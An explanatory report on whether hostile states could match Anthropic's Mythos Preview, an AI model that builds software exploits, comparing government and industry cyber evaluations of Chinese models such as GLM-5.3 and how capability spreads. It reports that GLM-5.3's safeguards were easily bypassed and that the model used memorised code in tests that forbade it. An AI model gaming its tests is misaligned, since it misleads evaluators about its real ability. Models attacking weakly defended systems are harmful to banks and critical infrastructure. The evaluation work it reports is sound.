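# Would hostile states build comparable dangerous AI models without warning?

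## The Mythos alarm of April 2026 and the argument it raised

On 7 April 2026 the San Francisco company Anthropic announced an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview, which it declined to release to the public. It is a large language model, a general-purpose system that reads and writes text and computer code, and Anthropic found it unusually good at breaking into software. By the end of the following week the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were all considering it as a possible danger to the financial system. Some officials were already reasoning that if one American company could build such a model, a company in a hostile country probably could too, and would not tell anyone first.

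Mythos Preview was a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. It was also closed, meaning that users could reach it only through its developer, who could monitor them and cut off their access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers set in training that determine what the model does) and run or modify the model on their own machines. Once a developer publishes the parameters, it cannot recall them.

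Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a restricted release instead of a public launch. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, received access to find and repair flaws in their own systems, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and said it was hurrying because "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". In June it added about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026) and put a version with extra safeguards on general sale. In October it moved the Glasswing members into a wider programme of tiered access for security professionals.

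### What the model could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security, and an exploit is working code that takes advantage of it. An attacker needs both, and Anthropic's earlier models had been far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

That changed with Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on flaws in the part of Firefox that runs the code on web pages. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Firefox's maker had already repaired the flaws, so the result measures the model's skill and is little evidence of the danger to Firefox users at the time. But in a separate run over roughly a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully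 patched programs, and Opus 4.6 had never done this. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also set the model to work overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do any of this. According to Carlini and colleagues, the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This suggests that a rival developer could arrive at the same capability while trying only to build a better programming assistant.

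The company also used the model to test software in daily use and reported thousands of severe vulnerabilities that its developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The company found it in a series of a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings.

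Outsiders could check little of this in April because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details. In late May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported on reviews of 1,752 suspected flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. The reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, found that about 91% were real but only 62% deserved the rating.

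The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and reported them in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also had it try to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human professional an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, built around industrial control equipment. Both networks were easier targets than a bank because they had no active defenders and the institute did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside them, but could not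 say whether well-defended systems would withstand it.

These results were soon surpassed. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, took over the first in 3 of 10, the score that had made Mythos Preview exceptional a few weeks earlier.

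Some people doubted the alarm. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, remarked that Anthropic was good at "scaring people" when it had a product to launch, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model triggers crisis meetings among top global officials* (2026). In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, and puts Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Discoveries jumped in April and May, but so did spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, got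 one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI still concluded that the capabilities were real and that the clearest advance was in exploits. Exploit-building is therefore the first thing to check when judging whether a rival has caught up, because a model that only finds flaws would have been less novel even in April.

### The April meetings

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risks from Mythos "and potential similar models" and were taking precautions. They summoned the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan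 could not attend, but his bank was already a Glasswing partner. Regulators class all the summoned banks as systemically important, meaning that trouble at one could spread. Some of Bloomberg's sources read Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was systemic and unrelated to the Trump administration's ongoing dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk.

Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. He also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement mentions continuing discussions with officials but no such agreement, and it presents the decision as the company's own. Officials knew about the model before the public did. A source quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources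 Say* (2026), a Reuters report, said that the company had briefed senior officials and key industry figures before the release.

The alarm then spread to the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank, which bring finance ministers and central bankers to Washington each year. In CBS News' *Full transcript* (2026), a television interview from the day before the meetings opened, IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva says that the world lacks the ability to protect the international monetary system against massive cyber risks, asks for more attention to guardrails for financial stability, and adds that "time is not our friend on this one". A war in the Middle East had been the expected subject of the week, but the new AI models were all that many people there wanted to talk about, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials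 warn*, a Financial Times report from the meetings.

Much of the discussion was about access. Large US banks were testing Mythos Preview, while several European regulators and executives had not seen it and could not judge the threat. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, called Anthropic a responsible company but worried about the model falling "in the wrong hands", and saw no governance framework able to deal with such things. The obvious forum was the Financial Stability Board, a group of regulators from the major economies chaired by Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey. It has mostly stayed out of cyber risk because some members are reluctant to disclose their weaknesses in a group that includes China. Finance chiefs of the smaller Group of Seven instead discussed an international framework for AI, but did not agree on how to create one.

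### Attack from outside, dependence inside

*Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, says officials and bankers were mindful that if a US company could create such technology, one in "a more hostile nation" likely could too, and Wall Street would get no "heads up". The report gives this concern one sentence, which names no official or country. The sentence is a reporter's summary of the mood, not an intelligence agency's forecast or a study's finding.

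Laila Khawaja, who covers US-China technology as research director at the consultancy Gavekal Technologies, said that AI capabilities were advancing faster than the frameworks meant to govern them, and that it was urgent to build guardrails "before these models become deeply embedded in critical systems like finance".

The two statements concern different dangers, so the second is not a remedy for the first. The officials feared an outside attack by someone using a model the victim has never seen. Khawaja was talking about models that banks install and come to depend on, which might then fail or misbehave. A bank that used no AI would avoid the danger Khawaja described but would still be fully exposed to the attack the officials feared.

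Finance was becoming more dependent on AI at the time. In the speech *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, observes that banks of all sizes are adopting AI tools. Bowman adds that on 17 April, the week of the spring meetings, US bank regulators clarified that their existing guidance on managing model risk does not apply to generative or agentic AI (systems that produce content or act on their own). The vice chair wanted other risk-management practices to cover these systems and did not want supervision to hinder adoption. Defending against one of the two dangers can also slightly worsen the other, since the quickest defence available in April was for banks to run a frontier model across their own systems.

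### The argument in six steps

Nobody at the meetings set out the officials' reasoning in full. A hostile state, for this purpose, is one willing to harm another's critical systems, or to let groups it shelters do so, and the label depends on who applies it. With the missing parts filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. A model that finds and exploits software flaws at scale exists.
2. Developers in hostile states will soon have a comparable model, one that can do the same dangerous task about as reliably, whatever its scores elsewhere.
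3. They will give no useful warning, meaning information that reaches defenders early enough, and is specific enough, to change what they do.
4. Someone would use the model against finance or other critical systems.
5. Defences take longer to build than the time left once the danger is plain.
6. So guardrails must be built now.

The test results above support the first step, at least for weakly defended targets. In the spring, the best evidence for the second step came from Anthropic's American competitors. Anthropic said in its May update that it expects models as capable as Mythos Preview to "soon be developed by many different AI companies", and GPT-5.5 supports that prediction. The AI Security Institute has since put the leading open-weight model 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Neither GPT-5.5 nor the open-weight result shows by itself that a developer in a hostile state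 has closed the gap.

The claim that there would be no warning had the least support in April. Anthropic had briefed officials, recruited partners and published results, and the claim assumed that a company under a hostile government would do none of these things. That may well be right, but defenders can learn of a model from sources other than its developer, and the officials did not consider those sources, at least in the remark as Bloomberg reported it.

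A state that has a capability also will not necessarily use it. Anthropic's announcement names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks, and these states have very different stakes in a working financial system.

The argument is stronger on time. Anthropic warned from the start that securing the world's software "might take years", while AI would advance substantially within months. By late May its partners had found more than 10,000 severe vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 severe flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. Those figures come from the first weeks of the effort, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon, but they show that fixing flaws had become slower than finding them.

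The conclusion depends heavily on what "guardrails" means. The word can cover any rule, technical limit or defence meant to prevent or contain harm, and Georgieva, Khawaja and the unnamed officials probably did not all have the same ones in mind. Bailey was unsure about timing. The governor told the Financial Times that rules introduced too early may miss their target and distort the technology's development, but that if they come too late "things can get out of control". This is a serious objection to rushing out detailed rules for AI developers, but a much weaker one to patching a bank's old software, which would be worth doing even if no hostile state ever built a comparable model.

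## What counts as a comparable model, and how far behind rivals are

Mythos Preview alarmed the officials because it could turn software flaws into working exploits, so a comparable model is one that matches it at that task.

A general score can overstate or understate a model's ability to exploit software flaws, and both happened in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, had the highest score of any Chinese model on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Yet when British and American government testers gave it 41 flaws to exploit, it never took full control of the target. A month later, another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3, which builds complete exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview. Z.ai made it from the same base model as GLM-5.2, which had scored well below Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index.

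How reliable a model must be also depends on the task. Someone building an exploit on a private machine can fail twenty times without anyone noticing, and needs only one success, so a model that succeeds one time in ten may be good enough. The same model may be far too unreliable to use inside a bank's network, where each failed step may set off an alarm.

### Percentages, points and months

Testers state the gap between two models in percentage points, scale points or months. Percentage points are the difference in the share of test tasks the models solve, and scale points are the difference in their scores on an index built from many tests. A gap in months is how long ago the frontier was at the rival's current level. Defenders need the gap in months, but testers have to derive it from percentage points or scale points, and the choices they make in doing so can double the result.

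The gap between two models in percentage points depends heavily on how hard the test is. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI models, gave GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview the same nine tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 92.9% for Mythos Preview, and came out slightly ahead on one high-school mathematics test. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which consists of 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The model receives each flaw together with its repair and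 earns credit for every stage it reaches on the way to full control.

The near-ties come from tests that both models have almost exhausted. To compare models across easy and hard tests, CAISI borrows a method from human examinations called item response theory. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

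The odds of success, p / (1 − p), then depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and sets the scale so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten. Chess ratings use the same convention.

If the leading model solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. A model rated 400 points lower has odds of 1 to 10, so it succeeds in one of eleven attempts, or about 9%. On a task that the leader solves 90% of the time, the lower-rated model succeeds 47% of the time, but on one that the leader solves 99% of the time, it still succeeds 91% of the time. The same gap in ability can therefore make much less difference on easy tasks than on hard ones.

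The method treats ability as a single quantity, so it cannot represent a model that is excellent at one kind of hacking and poor at another. CAISI also fits a separate scale for cyber, which in July was based on ExploitBench and three other sets of hacking exercises. But two models with the same score on that scale can still differ on the particular task that worries a bank.

### How eight index points became four months

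Epoch AI reports that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on its index, roughly the distance from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. It also puts the gap at four months. But in a later analysis it finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace a rise of 8 points takes about seven months.

Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when a rival has caught up. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counts an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if the model scores higher than an earlier frontier model in at least 5% of these recalculations. Under a stricter rule that required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

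Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, shows how the rule can work. It scored 151.6, and the first frontier model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5 in November 2025. By these scores, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. But if it beat Gemini 3 Pro in one recalculation out of twenty, the rule would count the two as level. The lag would then be measured from GPT-5.2's release in December, making it a little over four months.

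Epoch AI's stricter figure is about a month shorter than the seven months that the trend implies. The trend of 14 points a year is an average since September 2024, and the frontier rose faster than that between October 2025 and April 2026, so it gained 8 points in less time than usual. The 8-point gap is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points, or six to nine months at the average pace.

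Two earlier results from the same index differ even more. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by three months on average from January 2023 to October 2025, and that Chinese models lagged American ones by seven months, with a range of 4 to 14, over almost the same period. The open-weight and Chinese groups overlap a good deal, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, though some of the early open-weight leaders were American. The bigger difference is probably the rule for counting two models as level, and a lag in months means little unless that rule is known. The comparison of countries requires two models to be within one index point of each other, which is much stricter than the 5% rule.

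### The government tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models' cyber skills directly instead of using a general index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (released in April 2026). AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from exercises for people with a technical background but little security experience to eight that call for an expert with more than ten years in the field. For each model, it then found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two release dates.

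On these tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The institute also ran both models ten times on the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Mythos Preview had completed in April. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which put it nearly seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new. The institute's headline range of 4 to 7 months combines the two kinds of test. Its internal figure for open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months.

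CAISI's evaluation put DeepSeek V4-Pro about 8 months behind the frontier, which fits the British result on the simulated network better than the one on single tasks. CAISI agrees with its British counterpart that GLM-5.2's cyber skills resemble those of Opus 4.6, which is four months older. In general ability, CAISI places GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which is six months older. Z.ai had claimed more, putting the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a software test that CAISI wrote itself, and that no developer could have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6. Epoch AI likewise warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, may add to this unevenness.

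Small differences between models compound over a long attack. A model that gets through each stage 95% of the time will finish ten stages about 60% of the time, while one that gets through each stage 85% of the time will finish about 20% of the time. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes this pattern. Irregular found GLM-5.2 technically comparable to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on single tasks, but GLM-5.2 completed none of the company's multi-stage scenarios. It often got through reconnaissance or an early break-in but failed to build on that progress. AISI saw models stall in the same way, and could not tell whether they lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan.

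The rival models are cheaper to run. AISI estimates that, at list prices, one full run at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts help only on tasks that the model can sometimes solve, but on those tasks they can make up for much of its unreliability.

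The UK and US governments tested Kimi K3 together in July. In the UK AISI / CAISI assessment, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Because ExploitBench gives partial credit, the overall score doesn't show that Kimi K3 failed to reach the last stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, on any of the 41 flaws. The strongest models reached that stage on 20 flaws on average.

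On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. The most capable American models reached 28.5, and GLM-5.2 had reached 11. Kimi K3's average was close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, which was then five months old. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which no model had done before April. The testers call their results preliminary. The way Moonshot AI hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone.

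### GLM-5.3, the hard case

In July, the leading Chinese models could find flaws and carry out parts of an attack, but could not reliably build complete exploits. AISI had cautioned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 was the first serious candidate to do so. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and held back the parameters for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

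One of Z.ai's figures puts its model GLM-5.3 level with the best. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. But EvoLink, a company that sells access to GLM-5.3, notes that Z.ai's Chinese documentation gives the score as 83.5%, which would put the model slightly behind. EvoLink also reports that Z.ai's own comparison has Mythos 5 far ahead, at 78% to 54.4%, on ExploitBench, which tests exploiting vulnerabilities, the task that matters here.

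Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with the older Mythos Preview in its own tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the ability to build complete exploits was bound to spread, and that models with this ability "have now arrived". Vonk (2026) summarises their figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On a second set of 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded. An Anthropic researcher also left GLM-5.3 to work on a copy of a popular browser for a day. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention.

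Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting a free Chinese competitor as dangerous, but no obvious interest in conceding that it nearly matches Anthropic's own most famous model. Other testers also found a similar advance. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 roughly four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April.

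In the newest measurement, published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). That supports Z.ai's claim of a doubling, but a comparison with the predecessor does not show how close GLM-5.3 is to the frontier.

In October, Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios based on real incidents, and the model completed three at least once. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that this was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. The company had first seen the same progression in closed models with GPT-5.2, in December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months on this kind of task. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Astra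 completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, although the tests were not identical.

Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec reports that in about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on code memorized from training. This code sometimes provided an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what the model had already found. GLM-5.3 also used memorized code in separate tests that forbade it. Closed models rely on memorized code too, so the finding does not invalidate comparisons between them and GLM-5.3. But a high score at finding flaws in well-known software may overstate how well a model would do on a bank's private code, which it was not trained on.

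Sorted by task, the lags look like this. The figures for complete exploits and for multi-stage scenarios are inferred from release dates.

| Task | Rival model | Roughly level with | Lag | Tester or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
| Single hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| Complete exploits for known flaws | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | 4 months | Vonk |
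| Attack on a simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months | AISI |
| Multi-stage scenarios | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.2 | about 8 months | Pogorelec |
| General ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |

By the definition used here, GLM-5.3 is comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits for known flaws. It is not comparable to Mythos 5, even by its developer's numbers. It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview at taking over a whole network, because Irregular's scenarios and the British simulation are different tests.

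All these comparisons concern what a model can do without safeguards restricting it. CAISI switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models. An attacker without privileged access might therefore get more help from GLM-5.3 than from a stronger closed model that refuses the attacker's requests.

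### Could small models do it already?

Some security researchers doubt that rivals were far behind. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that people can find many of the same bugs without a model like Mythos, often at lower cost. It also reports that Aisle, a firm that sells AI-based security, claims its own system outperformed Mythos in several tests. Aisle has argued that small open-weight models can detect some of the flaws that Mythos Preview made famous.

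If that is right, the ability to find flaws was never scarce, and hostile states did not have to wait for a frontier model to get it. The software around a model would also matter a great deal. Aisle's system directs models through a search, divides up the work and checks the results. The government testers mostly used standard tools and did little to get the best out of each model, and AISI says its figures probably underestimate the open-weight models slightly for this reason. A well-funded team with good tools could be closer to the frontier than the published lag suggests.

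The claim is much weaker as evidence that small models are comparable to Mythos Preview. Identifying what is wrong with a faulty piece of code is far easier than searching an entire program for flaws. A model that flags all code as faulty will catch every famous bug, so the number of false alarms matters as much as the number of hits. Once a flaw is public, a newer model may also recall it from its training data.

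A model that can detect a flaw may not be able to exploit it. In June, GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters, failed every attempt at Anthropic's second exploit test. The ability of much smaller models to spot the same bugs is therefore a poor guide to what they could do in an attack.

### Is the gap closing?

Stanford University's AI Index puts the best American model only 2.7% ahead of its best Chinese rival. Bloomberg Intelligence has also described the gap as closing, but CAISI has described it as widening. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the gap in different units.

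A percentage lead on an index depends on where the scale starts. Epoch AI anchors its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so its zero is arbitrary. On that index, a 2.7% lead would be a little over 4 points, or nearly four months of progress at the recent pace. The entire advance from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is only 29%, so even a lead as small as 2.7% could reflect a lag that matters.

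A rival can also catch up in months while falling further behind in points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rose by about 6 points a year before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 14 points a year with them. A rival six months behind at the old pace trailed by 3 points, while one four months behind at the new pace trails by almost 5. The lag in months matters more for planning defences, because it indicates when today's frontier capability will appear elsewhere. The gap in points better indicates how a contest between the two sides' current models would go.

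The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. In mid-July, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index was more than 10 points behind the frontier. The release of Kimi K3 cut that to about 5 points in a day. An American model had first passed Kimi K3's score in early March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind when it was released. By 1 September, no Chinese model on the index had scored higher, and the lag had grown to almost six months. AISI and CAISI compare release dates, which captures the gap at its narrowest, while Epoch AI's averages include the time between releases.

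Allowing for these differences, the evidence that the gap is closing is strongest in cyber. AISI's estimate of the gap fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, and CAISI then put GLM-5.3 about four months behind. But these are only a few estimates, and they depend on a few models from two or three companies. The Chinese models also still look seven or eight months behind on long, multi-stage attacks. The gap in general ability shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's average rose slightly, from three months to four, and Kimi K3 then narrowed the gap again.

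GLM-5.3 also shows how suddenly a lag in cyber capability can shrink. It came two months after GLM-5.2. All of its gains over that model came from post-training, the stage in which developers refine a finished base model, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. The company writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training. Anyone forecasting from GLM-5.2's results in June would have expected Chinese models to reach the level of Mythos Preview much later than August.

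### Models that outsiders have not tested

Every published estimate of the lag compares models that outsiders have been able to test, but developers on both sides have others. Epoch AI points out that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety or commercial reasons, so its estimate may understate the true gap. Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed finance ministries, is not among the record-setting models on Epoch AI's index, where the record passes from one OpenAI model in March to another in April.

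Rivals can hold models back as well, and this pushes the other way. What testers measure is the time between two public appearances. The true lag is related to it as follows:

true lag = measured lag + time the frontier developer kept the capability private − time the rival kept it private

Suppose a Chinese company announces a comparable model four months after an American company does, so the measured lag is four months. If the American company had already used its model internally for two months before announcing it, and the Chinese company for one, the true lag is five months. If the Chinese company had instead kept its model private for five months, the true lag is one month. The lag can't be measured this way if a rival never announces its model.

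The officials had that last case in mind, and the published evaluations cannot rule it out. The evaluations do make it somewhat less likely that a secret Chinese model is far ahead of the public ones. Chinese companies compete for customers and investors by releasing strong models, so a company that hid a much better model would give up an advantage. This reasoning hardly applies to a model that a military or intelligence service has adapted for its own use, perhaps starting from published parameters.

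The evidence is also almost entirely about China. In these evaluations, AISI, CAISI and Irregular tested models from Chinese companies but none from Russia, Iran or North Korea. Those states may be years from building anything like GLM-5.3, but they can download it instead because Z.ai published its parameters.

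## How a dangerous capability spreads from one country to another

Z.ai took about four months to match Mythos Preview at building exploits, but the test results do not show how. The method matters to the officials' argument because only countries with many advanced chips can use some methods, while anyone with an internet connection can use others.

### Building it again

The knowledge that a capability is possible crosses borders at once, and nobody can slow its spread. After 7 April, every developer in the world knew that a language model could build working exploits, but not how to make one do so. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks, probably too soon for OpenAI to have copied anything, so the capability was likely within reach of any developer near the frontier. In June, the Chinese company 360 Technology said that it had developed its own version of Mythos, according to Axios' *China's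 new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. This claim is weak evidence that the company succeeded, but it does show what Chinese companies were aiming for.

GLM-5.3 shows how short the path to a dangerous capability can be for a developer that already has a good model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that training has two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of data, including much of the public internet. In post-training, the developer refines the model, partly by having it imitate good solutions and partly by giving it hard problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed.

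Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the post-training. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives results on ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-building tasks. With six hours per task, GLM-5.2 solved 39 and GLM-5.3 solved 130. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in the comparison, solved 293.

The gain suggests that a good base model already contains much of what it needs to build exploits. Building exploits also suits reward-based training, because a computer can automatically check whether an exploit works. Since GLM-5.2 is open-weight, any group with enough chips and skilled engineers could have started from the same base model as Z.ai.

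### Why training gets cheaper and the leaders stay ahead

The price of reaching a given level of ability falls every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with a simple model:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on computing power for training. The function f_h converts i into a number of computing operations, based on the price of hardware. The function f_a converts those operations into the model's performance, p, based on the efficiency of the training methods. Over time, both functions produce more from the same input.

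The improvement makes a fixed level of performance cheaper to reach each year, so more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets a fixed budget buy more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. Because the developers with the largest budgets also gain performance, they reach each new capability first and have usually moved on by the time others catch up. In practice, they also raise their budgets faster than others and keep some of their best methods secret.

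According to the paper, the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, and between 2012 and 2022 the computing needed for a standard image-recognition task halved every nine months. Together, these rates would halve the cost of training about every six and a half months, so a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $280 million in a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 roughly fits this pattern. It cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

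If the cost halves every h months and two developers have equally good methods, the one with the smaller budget reaches any given capability later by

delay = h × log₂(larger budget / smaller budget)

If the training budget needed to reach a given capability halves every six and a half months, a developer with a quarter of the leader's budget would be 13 months behind. The United States has about 74% of the world's high-end computing power for AI and China about 14%, according to Just Security. If training budgets differed in the same proportion, Chinese developers would be about 16 months behind. In the published tests, they are 4 to 8 months behind.

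This calculation is rough because the rate for training methods comes from image recognition, and national totals are a poor guide to what one company uses for one model. Chinese developers may also have better methods than the calculation assumes, or be getting help from American models and from chips that the national totals miss. There is evidence for each of these possibilities.

Pilz and colleagues add that the leaders' advantage shrinks wherever performance has a ceiling. Some cyberattacks have such a ceiling. If a model can already break into a bank's outdated server, a better model adds little. American developers' stronger models protect the bank only if the bank or its suppliers use them to find and repair the flaw first.

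### Papers and people

Much of what a developer needs is public. In a 2017 paper, Google researchers introduced attention, a way of working out which parts of a text matter to each other. Every large language model relies on it. Chinese researchers contribute heavily to the open literature. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee that they made up as much as half of the researchers represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022.

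Methods also spread quickly among Chinese companies. DeepSeek developed and published a form of attention that needs less computation, and Z.ai and others adopted it. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes an analyst who says that such algorithms cut the complexity of the calculation by a factor of ten, and that Chinese companies found them because they had fewer chips. This would explain part of the difference between the 16 months above and the measured lag.

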